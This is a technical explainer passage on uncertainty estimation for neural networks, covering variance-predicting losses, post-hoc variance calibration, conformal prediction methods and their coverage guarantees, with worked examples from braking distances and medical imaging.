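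Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, investigated which of these happens in practice. They took networks trained only to predict a mean and attached linear variance outputs to different layers. Intermediate layers usually gave better variances than the last layer. They then replaced the last layer's linear variance output with a small network. With a well-chosen penalty on its weights, the small network closed the gap on ten of 13 prediction tasks, so on most tasks the information was still in the last layer. On two tasks it did not close the gap, as one would expect if the information had been lost. With a badly chosen penalty, the small network could fail completely.

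Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, also think that the faithful loss isolates the variance too strictly. They stop the variance loss from changing the mean output but let it influence the shared layers with a weight of 0.1. Their task was to predict a property of air particles from routine measurements, using uncertainty to choose which cases to label next. With their selection rule, the best R² (the share of variance that the predictions explain) was 0.76 with their loss, 0.74 with the faithful loss and 0.73 with the plain NLL. When they chose cases at random, their loss and the plain NLL both reached 0.73 and the faithful loss reached 0.71. The advantage over the plain NLL seems to depend on how the uncertainties are used. They measured only the accuracy of the mean, not whether the variances were correct.

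### Comparing the repairs

Jordahn and colleagues compared most of these repairs on predicting ten properties of molecules, the age of faces in photographs, house prices and the release years of songs. The comparison included a network that outputs the Gaussian's natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), instead of the mean and variance. In their own method, they train an ordinary network on squared error and freeze it. They then fit a linear variance output to each of its layers on held-out data and average the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean. Nix and Weigend had already fitted a variance on held-out data in 1994, but with shallow networks and a final phase of joint training.

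To make the comparison fair, the researchers let the older methods use the held-out data too. They multiplied all of a network's predicted variances by one constant, chosen to minimise the NLL on those data. The best constant is the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance. The table shows the NLL on test data before and after this rescaling. Lower is better, and values are comparable only within a task.

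| Task | Rescaled? | Plain NLL | Natural parameters | β-NLL | Faithful | Post-hoc variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, orbital energy | No | 281 | 264 | 62 | 164 | – |
| | Yes | −1.94 | −1.91 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
| Molecules, internal energy | No | 28.5 | 20.2 | 30.1 | 27.2 | – |
| | Yes | −2.93 | −2.98 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Age from a photograph | No | 27.4 | 54.9 | 12.1 | 104 | – |
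| | Yes | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| House prices | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.49 | – |
| | Yes | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The raw variances for molecules and faces were useless, but correcting them with a single constant fixed most of the error. After that correction, the plain NLL from 1994 did about as well as later, more elaborate methods. For house prices, the raw variances were usable without correction, probably because training stopped before the network could fit its training points. The post-hoc variance had the best NLL on ten of the 13 tasks, and β-NLL had the best on the other three.

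Jordahn and colleagues report that all the methods predicted the mean about equally accurately on most tasks, and that they generally did not see networks neglecting hard regions. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the validation NLL was best. That point comes early because the variance collapses, so the mean is still undertrained, which looks like an optimisation failure. Jordahn and colleagues instead used the mean's error to decide when to stop. Most of their networks ended up with variances that were far too small but ranked in roughly the right order, and a constant can correct their size.

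Early stopping can't explain the result of the sine experiment, which ran for ten million updates. Each result probably holds in its own setting. The sine data had almost no noise, so any region the network was quick to fit came to dominate the rest, while the networks for molecules and faces were large enough to fit nearly all their training points. An average over a test set could also hide a small group of neglected cases, which worries Zhou and colleagues.

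Adjusting every variance by the same constant can't correct their order. On some molecular properties, the networks trained with the faithful loss made larger errors on the molecules for which they predicted lower variance. On four of the energy targets, including the internal energy in the table, each older method assigned nearly the same variance to every molecule. The post-hoc variances differed between molecules, and the NLL was clearly better.

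The post-hoc method also needed few held-out cases. On one energy target, it beat the older methods with only 200, about 0.2% of the size of the training set. It can also be used on models that take too much compute to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, using 10,000 held-out molecules. For one model, the NLL fell from 0.29 with a single constant variance to −1.36 with the post-hoc method. For the other, it fell from −0.35 to −1.94.

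### Cross-fitting and the limits of a better loss

Holding out data to fit the variance is a problem when labelled cases are scarce, because the mean network can't train on the held-out cases. Regier avoids this with cross-fitting. He divides the data into ten parts and trains ten mean networks, each on a different nine of the parts. Each network then predicts the part it wasn't trained on. This gives an out-of-sample error for every case, and a separate network learns the variance from those errors.

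He tested the method on problems where a network has to infer unknown quantities from simulated measurements. One problem had 200 unknowns and 10,000 simulated examples. The ratio in the table is the average squared error divided by the predicted variance. It should be 1, and a higher value means overconfidence.

| Method | Ratio | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
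| Plain NLL | 1.095 | −141.3 | 0.234 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 1.082 | −140.4 | 0.233 |
| Separate losses for mean and variance | 1.090 | −141.1 | 0.235 |
| Plain NLL, rescaled on new data | 1.002 | −140.9 | 0.234 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 | −128.4 | 0.212 |

Changing the loss barely affected the overconfidence, because both alternatives still learn the variance from errors on cases the mean was trained on. Regier confirmed the cause by keeping the mean networks and replacing their errors on held-out cases with errors on their own training cases. The means were just as accurate, but the ratio rose to 1.15.

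A ratio of 1.09 is mild, with standard deviations about 4% too small. On a harder problem, plain training gave a ratio of 1.51, or standard deviations 19% too small. Some of the gain in likelihood comes from averaging, because the cross-fitting row uses three mean networks for each part. With only one network per part, the log-likelihood was −133.9, still well above the other methods.

Rescaling the variance corrected the ratio here but barely improved the likelihood, which seems to contradict the results on molecules. The difference may be due to when training stopped. Regier stopped training the plain networks at the best validation likelihood. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that this practice ends training before the network has finished learning the mean, and rescaling the variance cannot improve the mean. Regier also reused training settings tuned for the plain NLL, so β-NLL might have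 done somewhat better with settings tuned for it.

Cross-fitting takes roughly ten times as long to train when each network uses the whole graphics processor. It made no difference on problems with only two unknowns, where 10,000 examples were enough to keep the mean from overfitting.

### What a stated variance allows

The braking estimator's mean of 42 m and variance of 9 m² give a 95% interval of about 36 to 48 m, two standard deviations either side, if both numbers are correct and the errors are Gaussian. If the shape of the errors is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality still limits how many can be large:

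P(|Y − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

This is because errors of at least kσ have squares of at least k²σ², so if they made up more than 1/k² of the cases, they alone would push the variance above σ². At k = 2, the inequality guarantees only that at least 75% of stops fall strictly between 36 and 48 m. Some distributions reach this limit. If three-quarters of stops took 42 m and the rest were split equally between 36 and 48 m, the variance would be 9 m² and a quarter of the stops would be two standard deviations from the mean. Guaranteeing 95% requires k = √20, or about 4.47, which widens the interval to between 28.6 and 55.4 m.

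A planner who only cares about long stops can use a one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of exceeding μ + kσ to 1/(1 + k²). The car then has at most a 20% chance of needing more than 48 m, compared with 2.3% if the errors are Gaussian.

Neither calculation is valid if the stated variance is wrong. If the true standard deviation is 3 m and the network reports 1 m, the interval of two stated standard deviations either side of the mean covers about 50% of Gaussian errors, and Chebyshev's inequality doesn't guarantee any coverage. If the network correctly reports 3 m but predicts a mean that is 3 m too low, Gaussian coverage still falls from 95% to 84%.

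Rescaling the predicted variances on held-out data restores a weaker form of Chebyshev's limit. After rescaling, the ratios of squared error to variance average exactly 1 on those data. Any case two or more standard deviations from its prediction has a ratio of at least 4, so at most a quarter of the held-out cases can be that far off. This limit holds even if the individual variances are wrong, but it applies only on average over cases, and only approximately to new cases.

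Jordahn and colleagues measured how often intervals contained the true value and averaged the results over the 13 tasks. All the variances below either come from held-out data or were rescaled using it.

| Stated coverage | Constant variance | Plain NLL | β-NLL | Faithful | Post-hoc variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.8% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 84.8% | 88.6% |
| 95% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 89.5% | 96.8% |
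| 99% | 92.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 98.8% |

With the plain NLL, the 80% intervals were too wide, while the 99% intervals missed twice as often as they should have. This usually happens when most errors are small and a few are much larger than expected under a Gaussian. An engineer who checked only the 95% intervals would think the Gaussian assumption was fine, but the rare large errors are the dangerous ones for braking. Conformal prediction can correct the average coverage of such intervals without assuming a shape for the error distribution.

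### Why one network does not report epistemic uncertainty

*Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, an early paper on error bars for neural networks, splits a prediction's error into the gap between the network's output and the true average for that input, and the noise around that average. A variance output is a single number, and how much of each it includes depends on the data used to fit it.

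A variance fitted to the network's training errors mostly reflects noise, and usually understates it. On held-out cases, the expected squared error is the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. For example, if the noise variance is 4 m² and the mean is off by 3 m, a variance output fitted to held-out errors should learn 13 m². That is the right variance for an interval, but it doesn't separate the 4 m² of noise from the 9 m² that a better model would remove.

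The output also doesn't show how much the network's prediction depends on the particular training data. Suppose again that the noise variance is 4 m². An average of 1,000 stops on dry roads has a variance of 0.004 m², and an average of two stops on gravel has a variance of 2 m². The total variance for the next stop should therefore be about 4 m² on dry roads and 6 m² on gravel, but a network that has learned the noise correctly outputs 4 m² for both. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues studied the missing variance, which comes from uncertain weights, for generalised linear regression models in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*. They found that it can be roughly inversely proportional to the density of the data where data are dense.

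A network has no errors from which to learn a variance on inputs unlike any in the data, so its output there is an extrapolation that may be high or low. Jordahn and colleagues tested whether the variance could distinguish familiar molecules from those in a different collection, using the AUROC, which here is the probability that an unfamiliar molecule gets a higher variance than a familiar one. Networks trained with the plain NLL scored 0.92 when they predicted one of the energies but only 0.68 for the orbital energy. The post-hoc variance did better on the orbital energy, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.71 on the other. The faithful loss scored 0.40 on the orbital energy, so the unfamiliar molecules tended to get lower variances than the familiar ones. A deep ensemble of networks that predict a variance recovers part of the missing uncertainty.

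## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and why?

Conformal prediction uses the errors a model made on labelled cases outside its training data, and makes the interval wide enough to have contained most of those cases. Unlike an interval calculated from a stated variance, a conformal interval doesn't depend on Gaussian errors or on an accurate mean and variance. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version most people now use.

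### The algorithm on 19 calibration cases

The developer trains the model and then leaves it alone. The next choice is a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is large when the answer y fits the model's prediction for x badly. For the braking estimator, the simplest score is the absolute residual, the gap in metres between a stopping distance and the prediction. The rest is mechanical:

1. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases.
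2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input x, put every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q into the prediction set.

Suppose the estimator's errors on 19 calibration stops, sorted, were 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.5, 3.9, 4.4, 5.0, 5.8 and 9.2 m. At α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 5.8 m. If the estimator predicts 42 m for a new stop, the prediction set is the interval from 36.2 to 47.8 m.

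### Why the interval contains the truth 90% of the time

The new stop also has an error, although nobody knows it yet. If the 20 stops are exchangeable, every ordering of their errors is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new error therefore has a 1/20 probability of holding each rank, from smallest to largest.

If the new error has rank 18 or lower, at most 17 calibration errors are smaller, so it is below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest calibration error, and the interval contains the true distance. If it has rank 19 or 20, at least 18 calibration errors are smaller, so it exceeds the threshold and the interval does not contain the true distance. The probability of coverage is therefore 18/20 = 0.9. The argument uses only the order of the errors, so it holds for any network and any error distribution.

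The proof also explains the n + 1 in the formula. With 20 calibration cases, the new score has 21 possible ranks, so the formula gives k = ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19, and coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. If a developer instead took the 18th smallest score because 18 is 90% of 20, coverage would be only 18/21, or 86%. With fewer than nine cases, k is larger than n at α = 0.1, so no calibration score can serve as the threshold and the set has to include every possible answer.

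Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general result:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound requires that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, and that the developer fix the score function without using the calibration cases. The upper bound also requires that no two scores tie. If every answer had the same score, every set would contain every answer and coverage would be 100%. Without ties, 1,000 calibration cases keep coverage between 90% and 90.1%.

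Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Scans drawn at random from a hospital's archive, without putting any back, are exchangeable even though each draw changes what is left. Twenty consecutive stops during which the brakes heat up are not exchangeable, because the last stop differs systematically from the first.

### What the 90% averages over

The probability is over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. If many developers each recorded 19 stops and then made one new interval, about 90% of their intervals would contain the true distance. One developer who keeps using the same calibration set may get long-run coverage somewhat above or below 90%. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it averages over all kinds of cases, so coverage may be much lower on wet roads or for one group of patients.

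The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets. Suppose the estimator always predicts 0 m. Its errors then equal the stopping distances, and if the 18th smallest is 58 m, every interval runs from −58 to 58 m. These intervals have 90% coverage but are useless to a planner. A scan reader whose scores were random would include each of its three labels 90% of the time, for an average of 2.7 labels per set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore call the choice of score an important engineering decision. A supplier's claim of 90% coverage is no evidence of the model's quality, so a buyer should ask how large the sets are.

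### Scores for classes

The simplest score for a classifier is one minus the probability that the model gives a label. Sets built from this score are called least ambiguous sets (LAC). Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead score a label by adding its probability to those of all the more probable labels. Here are both scores for a scan to which the scan reader gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

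| Label | Probability | LAC score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Suspicious | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Malignant | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Each score needs its own threshold from the calibration scans. Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for LAC and 0.90 for APS. LAC includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30, so its set is {benign}. APS, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe it, adds labels from the most probable down until their total probability reaches the threshold. Benign alone gives 0.67, and adding suspicious brings the total to 0.91, so the APS set is {benign, suspicious}.

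LAC produces the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. If the model's probabilities are right, a hard scan with probabilities of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29 gets two labels from LAC, which contain the truth only 71% of the time, while an easy scan with 0.98 for benign gets one label and 98% coverage. APS would list all three labels for the hard scan. That seems better for a system that should warn a doctor about ambiguous scans, although it depends on the model giving roughly correct probabilities.

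With many classes, APS sets can become enormous. Suppose an image classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top label 0.80 and spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over the rest. Each of the other labels adds only 0.0002, so APS needs about 500 of them to reach 0.90. *Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (2023) attributes large sets to these small probabilities, which are badly miscalibrated in image classifiers. Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for labels far down the list:

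s = (total probability of labels ranked above y) + u · p_y + λ · max(0, rank of y − k₀)

Here p_y is the probability of label y, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The developer chooses the penalty λ and the number k₀ of labels exempt from it. With λ = 0.01, k₀ = 5 and a recalibrated threshold of 0.95, the set in the example shrinks to 19 labels.

*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) compared the methods on nine ImageNet classifiers, after fitting a temperature to each. APS and RAPS both had almost exactly the intended coverage, and RAPS had much smaller sets. Adding classes until their softmax scores summed to the target level, without a conformal threshold, gave coverage slightly below the target. A larger penalty in RAPS makes the sets smaller but more alike in size, so their size is less useful for identifying hard images.

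### Empty sets

A conformal set can be empty. This happens with LAC when the model is more accurate than the user requires. Suppose the scan reader's top label is right for 970 of 1,000 scans and the user asks for 90% coverage. With plenty of calibration data and no ties, only about 900 of the sets will contain the true label, so roughly 70 or more must leave out a correct top label. LAC never includes a less probable label without the top one, so those sets are empty.

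APS can produce empty sets for the opposite reason. If the developer applies step 4 literally and keeps only labels with scores up to 0.90, the easy scan with 0.98 for benign gets an empty set because even its top label scores above 0.90. The developer can avoid this by adding labels until their total reaches the threshold.

An empty set doesn't mean that none of the labels is correct, and it isn't reliable evidence that the input is unusual. A developer can avoid empty sets by always including the model's top label, which can't lower coverage, or make them less common by choosing a smaller α. A hospital that wants to treat empty sets as alarms should first check how often they occur on ordinary scans.

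### Scores for numbers

Absolute residuals give every interval the same width. If stopping distances vary little on dry roads and a lot on patchy ones, the intervals will be too wide on dry roads and too narrow on patchy ones. Dividing each residual by a predicted standard deviation σ(x) gives intervals of the form μ(x) ± q·σ(x), which are wider where the predicted noise is greater. These intervals are still symmetric, even though a car is more likely to stop 10 m beyond the predicted distance than 10 m short of it.

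Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) accounts for the asymmetry. The developer trains a network to predict two quantiles, such as the distances that 5% and 95% of stops stay below. For the 95% quantile, the training loss is 0.95 for each metre the estimate is too low and 0.05 for each metre it is too high. Raising the estimate slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.95 per metre for each stop above it and increases the loss by 0.05 per metre for each stop below it. These changes balance when 5% of stops are above the estimate.

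The network's quantiles may be wrong, so CQR scores each calibration case by how far the truth lies outside them:

s = max(lower − y, y − upper)

If the predicted quantiles are 37 and 49 m, a stop of 51 m scores 2, and a stop of 45 m scores −4 because it is 4 m inside the nearer end. The developer then moves both ends outwards by the threshold q. At q = 1.5, the interval becomes 35.5 to 50.5 m. If the original interval was wider than necessary, q is negative and the interval shrinks.

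Angelopoulos and Bates prefer CQR to scaled residuals because a standard deviation has no fixed relation to the quantiles of an unknown distribution. They add that CQR usually does better in practice. Scaled residuals remain common because standard software already trains networks to output a mean and a variance. One limitation of CQR is that it moves the ends of the interval by the same number of metres on every road.

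### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses some labelled cases only for calibration, but a hospital with few scans may want to train on all of them. The hospital can't simply calibrate on the training cases, because the model has already fitted them.

Full conformal prediction solves this by training on the new case too. For each candidate label, the software adds the new scan to the training data with that label, retrains the model and scores all n + 1 cases. It keeps the label if the new scan's score is no higher than the 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores. When the candidate is the true label, the model has trained on all n + 1 cases in the same way, so their scores are exchangeable and the ranking proof applies. This requires a training procedure that gives the same result whatever the order of the cases.

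Full conformal prediction requires one training run per candidate label for every new input. A three-class scan reader would need three runs per scan, and an ImageNet classifier would need 1,000 per photograph. A stopping distance has infinitely many candidate values, so developers test a grid of values or use shortcuts that exist for a few simple models.

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) made full conformal prediction fast enough for ImageNet in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*. They kept CLIP, a large pretrained model that links images to text, and refitted only a linear classifier on top of it. They estimated that refitting by gradient descent would take about 500 seconds per image. Using a formula to update the classifier for one added image, instead of refitting it, reduced this to 0.33 seconds. Adding a fast conformal predictor that first discards the least likely labels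 reduced it to about 30 milliseconds. This first stage may discard the true label 0.5% of the time, so at α = 0.1 the second stage is allowed an error rate of 9.5% to keep the total within 10%.

The comparison covered 11 image datasets with an average of 16 labelled images per class. Split conformal prediction used half of those images to fit the classifier and the other half to calibrate.

| Method, α = 0.1 | Average coverage | Mean set size | Median set size | Sets with one label |
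|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 90.7% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 64.0% |
| Full | 90.1% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 69.3% |
| Full, after discarding labels | 90.7% | 2.3 | 1.9 | 68.1% |

Full conformal prediction gave more sets with a single label but larger ones for difficult images, so the mean size hardly changed. Its coverage also varied less from one calibration sample to another. The fast update only approximates a full refit, so the coverage theorem no longer strictly applies. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu found negligible differences from exact versions, but coverage fell slightly below the target with only four images per class. A developer who needs the theorem to hold would have to use split conformal prediction or the slower exact refits.

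### Bounding the share of a tumour missed

Coverage counts each answer as right or wrong, so it is a poor measure for the outline of an organ or tumour. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* (Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues, 2026) applied APS to a network that outlines the heart and lungs on CT scans, treating every pixel as a case and calibrating on the pixels of 2,407 image slices. Coverage of 90% then means that the sets contain the correct label for 90% of pixels. Because organ boundaries occupy a small part of an image, the sets could in principle reach 90% while missing the correct label at every boundary pixel.

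The maps were still informative. Uncertain pixels clustered along the boundaries, and the sets changed faster with α where the network had drawn an organ that the reference outline lacked. Filtering hearts by this rate of change would have removed 136 of 237 false ones, but also 94 of 944 real ones. Such results are useful for checking a product before purchase, but they come from the experiment, not the coverage theorem.

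Conformal risk control puts the bound on a loss that the developer chooses, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that the outline leaves out. Let λ be a setting that makes the outline more generous as it increases, and let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration case i, which is never more than B. The method uses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 19 scans, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the left side is at most 0.1 when the 19 missed shares sum to at most 1, an average of 5.3%. With 1,000 scans, the average can be as high as 9.91%. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows one miss in 19 cases, so it selects the 18th smallest score, as before.

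*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves that the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the true average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Since λ′ doesn't depend on the order of the cases, exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss at λ′ equal to the expected average, so it is at most α. The chosen setting is at least as generous as λ′, because the formula uses B, the worst loss the new case could have, in place of its true loss. A more generous setting cannot increase the loss, so the bound also holds at the chosen setting.

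That last step requires a loss that never rises as the outline grows. The share of tumour missed meets this condition, but the share of marked pixels that are healthy does not, because it can rise or fall. For such losses the original method can fail by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for some of them and applies one to the overlap between predicted and true tumour outlines. The original theorem also requires the loss to be α or below at the most generous setting, which marking the whole image always achieves.

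Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. With a target of 10%, the average share of a polyp missed was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. An average of 10% could come from missing a tenth of every polyp or from missing one polyp in ten entirely. A hospital that finds the second unacceptable could instead set the loss to 1 when the outline misses more than half of a polyp and 0 otherwise. This loss also never rises as the outline grows.

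An outline, like a prediction set, can meet its target by being too large. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) addresses this by including the risk control step when fine-tuning the network. On polyp images, this reduced the false positive rate by an average of 23% to 42%, depending on the target, while keeping the missed share within that target.

### Prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied class-based conformal sets to a system for detecting cancer in prostate biopsies. They trained the system on 6,951 biopsies from 1,069 men in a Swedish screening trial, calibrated on 837 from another 123 men, and tested on 794 from 123 more. They based the score on the predicted probability of each label. They calibrated benign and cancerous biopsies separately so that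 the allowed error rate would apply to each class. If the set contained both labels, the system flagged the biopsy for a pathologist.

| 794 test biopsies, 99.9% confidence | Without conformal prediction | With conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Correct single answer | 780 (98%) | 618 (78%) |
| Flagged for a pathologist | 0 | 175 (22%) |

Ten of the 14 errors were cancers that the system called benign, and the one remaining error was also a missed cancer. Most of the improvement comes from not answering the doubtful cases. With two classes, these sets amount to two cutoffs on the predicted probability of cancer, and a pathologist reviews every case in between. A plain confidence threshold that flagged 22% of biopsies would probably have removed many of the same errors, but the study doesn't report that comparison. Conformal prediction adds a rule for setting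 the cutoffs from an allowed error rate.

The calibration set is too small to support the 99.9% figure. It held 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, but the standard rule needs at least 999 in a class before it can exclude that label at α = 0.001. With so few, it could have excluded neither label and would have flagged every biopsy. Olsson and colleagues describe calculating the share of calibration cases with more extreme scores than the new biopsy, apparently without the standard correction of counting the new biopsy too. That method excludes a label only if the new score is more extreme than every calibration score in that class. This happens to the true label in about one in 472 benign biopsies and one in 367 with cancer, so the data support an error rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. At those rates, one would expect about two errors in the test set, and there was one. This calculation also treats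 biopsies as exchangeable, although each man contributed about seven.

Grading the cancers was much harder. Without conformal prediction, the system gave the wrong grade on a five-point scale to 117 of 354 cancers (33%). At 80% confidence, the conformal sets excluded the pathologist's grade in 62 cases and were empty in seven, for a miss rate of 19.5%, close to the 20% allowed. The sets contained a single, correct grade for only 37% of cancers and several grades for 43%. Pathologists also disagree about grades. On 87 other biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the 80% sets contained 83% of the specialists' individual votes.

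The researchers also tested the system on 179 biopsies with rare tissue types, many of them benign growths that resemble cancer. Conformal prediction reduced the number of errors from 44 (25%) to three, but the system flagged 143 biopsies (80%) and didn't give a correct single answer for any of the benign growths. The low error count is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee, because these biopsies didn't come from the same population as the calibration set. On slides from a different scanner, the error rate exceeded the allowed rate at every confidence level.

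## Does the guarantee hold for each patient, class or group?

Suppose a hospital's conformal sets contain the true answer for 95% of the patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, but for only 45% of everyone else. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The prediction sets meet a 90% target exactly, but for one patient in ten they are more likely to miss the truth than to contain it. This is possible because the conformal theorem guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients was high enough to keep the average at 95%.

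Coverage can be uneven even when the model is good. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which an input x and an outcome y are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because x doesn't help predict y, the sensible 90% interval for y is −1.64 to 1.64 whatever x is. But the smallest region of the x–y plane that holds 90% of cases is a disc of radius 2.15. A method that takes its intervals from this disc covers 97% of outcomes at x = 0, 56% at x = 2 and none beyond x = 2.15, where its intervals are empty.

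### Why no method can cover every input

A patient would prefer conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds among people with exactly her measurements. Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee this for a continuous input without assumptions about the data, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version that also covers class labels. Any method with such a guarantee must give infinitely long intervals with probability at least 1 − α. For classes, it must include each label, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, a three-class scan reader would list at least 2.7 labels on average, no fewer than if its scores were random.

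The proof compares two worlds whose data usually look the same. In the first, one stop in a million happens at a speed between 80.000 and 80.001 km/h, and a method gives an interval of 36 to 48 m there. A record of 1,000 stops has a 99.9% chance of containing none from that narrow range. The second world differs only within the range, where a car is equally likely to stop at any distance up to 10 km. Records with no stops from the range look the same in both worlds, so the method gives the same interval, which covers only about 0.1% of stops in the range in the second world. To meet its guarantee there, the method would need an interval of about 9 km, and it would have to give that interval in the first world too. Replacing 10 km with larger and larger distances rules out any finite length. For labels, every scan in the narrow range is malignant in one version of the second world and benign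 in another, so the method has to include both labels.

The theorem is about methods that make no assumptions, and such methods can't rule out even an absurd stopping distance of 10 km. If outcomes change smoothly with the input, as Lei and Wasserman assume, their method approaches conditional coverage as the data grow. The theorem also doesn't apply to inputs that repeat exactly, such as a yes-or-no answer, because the data then contain many cases with the same input.

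Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could practically meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method that misses at most 0.5% of all patients meets it, because even if every miss falls in one such subgroup, that subgroup's miss rate is at most 0.5/10, or 5%. They prove that, for continuous inputs, essentially no method does better than this kind of construction. For Gaussian errors with constant variance, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, and every patient gets the wider ones. The intervals have to be this wide because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

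Useful guarantees therefore apply to a limited set of groups. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists the main options in current research as coverage within chosen groups, within each class, or under a chosen family of reweightings of the data.

### A separate threshold for each group or class

Mondrian conformal prediction divides the calibration cases into categories and computes a separate threshold for each. If the categories are groups that the system can identify from the input, such as scanner models, it uses the threshold for the new scan's group. If the categories are classes, the new scan's class is unknown, so the system tests each candidate label against the threshold for that class. For example, it includes "malignant" in the prediction set if that label's score is typical of malignant calibration scans. The ranking proof applies within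 each category, so coverage is at least 1 − α in all of them.

Vovk tested a separate threshold for each class on a dataset of 4,601 messages, with an allowed error rate of 5%. He used 999 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over eight random splits.

| | One threshold | A threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on genuine email | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Errors on spam | 9.1% | 5.2% |
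| Sets with both labels | 0.4% | 1.2% |

With a single threshold, the error rate was also 6.7% for messages containing few dollar signs and 2.9% for the rest. Class-wise thresholds aren't guaranteed to remove this difference. A guarantee for each of these groups would require making them separate categories with their own thresholds.

A developer can also choose a different α for each class. A hospital might allow the sets to omit "malignant" for 1% of malignant lesions and "benign" for 10% of benign ones. Separate rates often reflect how serious each error is better than one overall rate does, but they control only how often the sets omit each true label, not the expected loss from a decision.

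Each category needs enough calibration cases, and Vovk suggests keeping a typical category above about 100. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 calibration scans and wants coverage for both sexes, two age bands, two scanners and two sites. Mondrian categories can't overlap, so the hospital needs 16 categories, which average about 62 scans each, and some will have far fewer. Prediction sets also get larger for groups on which the model performs poorly. The method raises coverage from 45% to 90% in the neglected tenth of patients by adding labels to their sets, without adding information about which label is right.

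With a shared threshold, coverage is worst for rare classes. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, explain that networks trained on unbalanced data are less confident about minority classes, so the usual scores cover those classes too rarely. They multiply the nonconformity score by a factor based on the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. In one example, two photographs had top softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly but ranked the true class 27th for the second. The logit-based measure was 32.5 and 14.1, respectively. The adjustment gives unfamiliar images larger prediction sets, which may help when a class is too rare to have its own threshold, but the formal guarantee is still only marginal.

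### Groups that overlap

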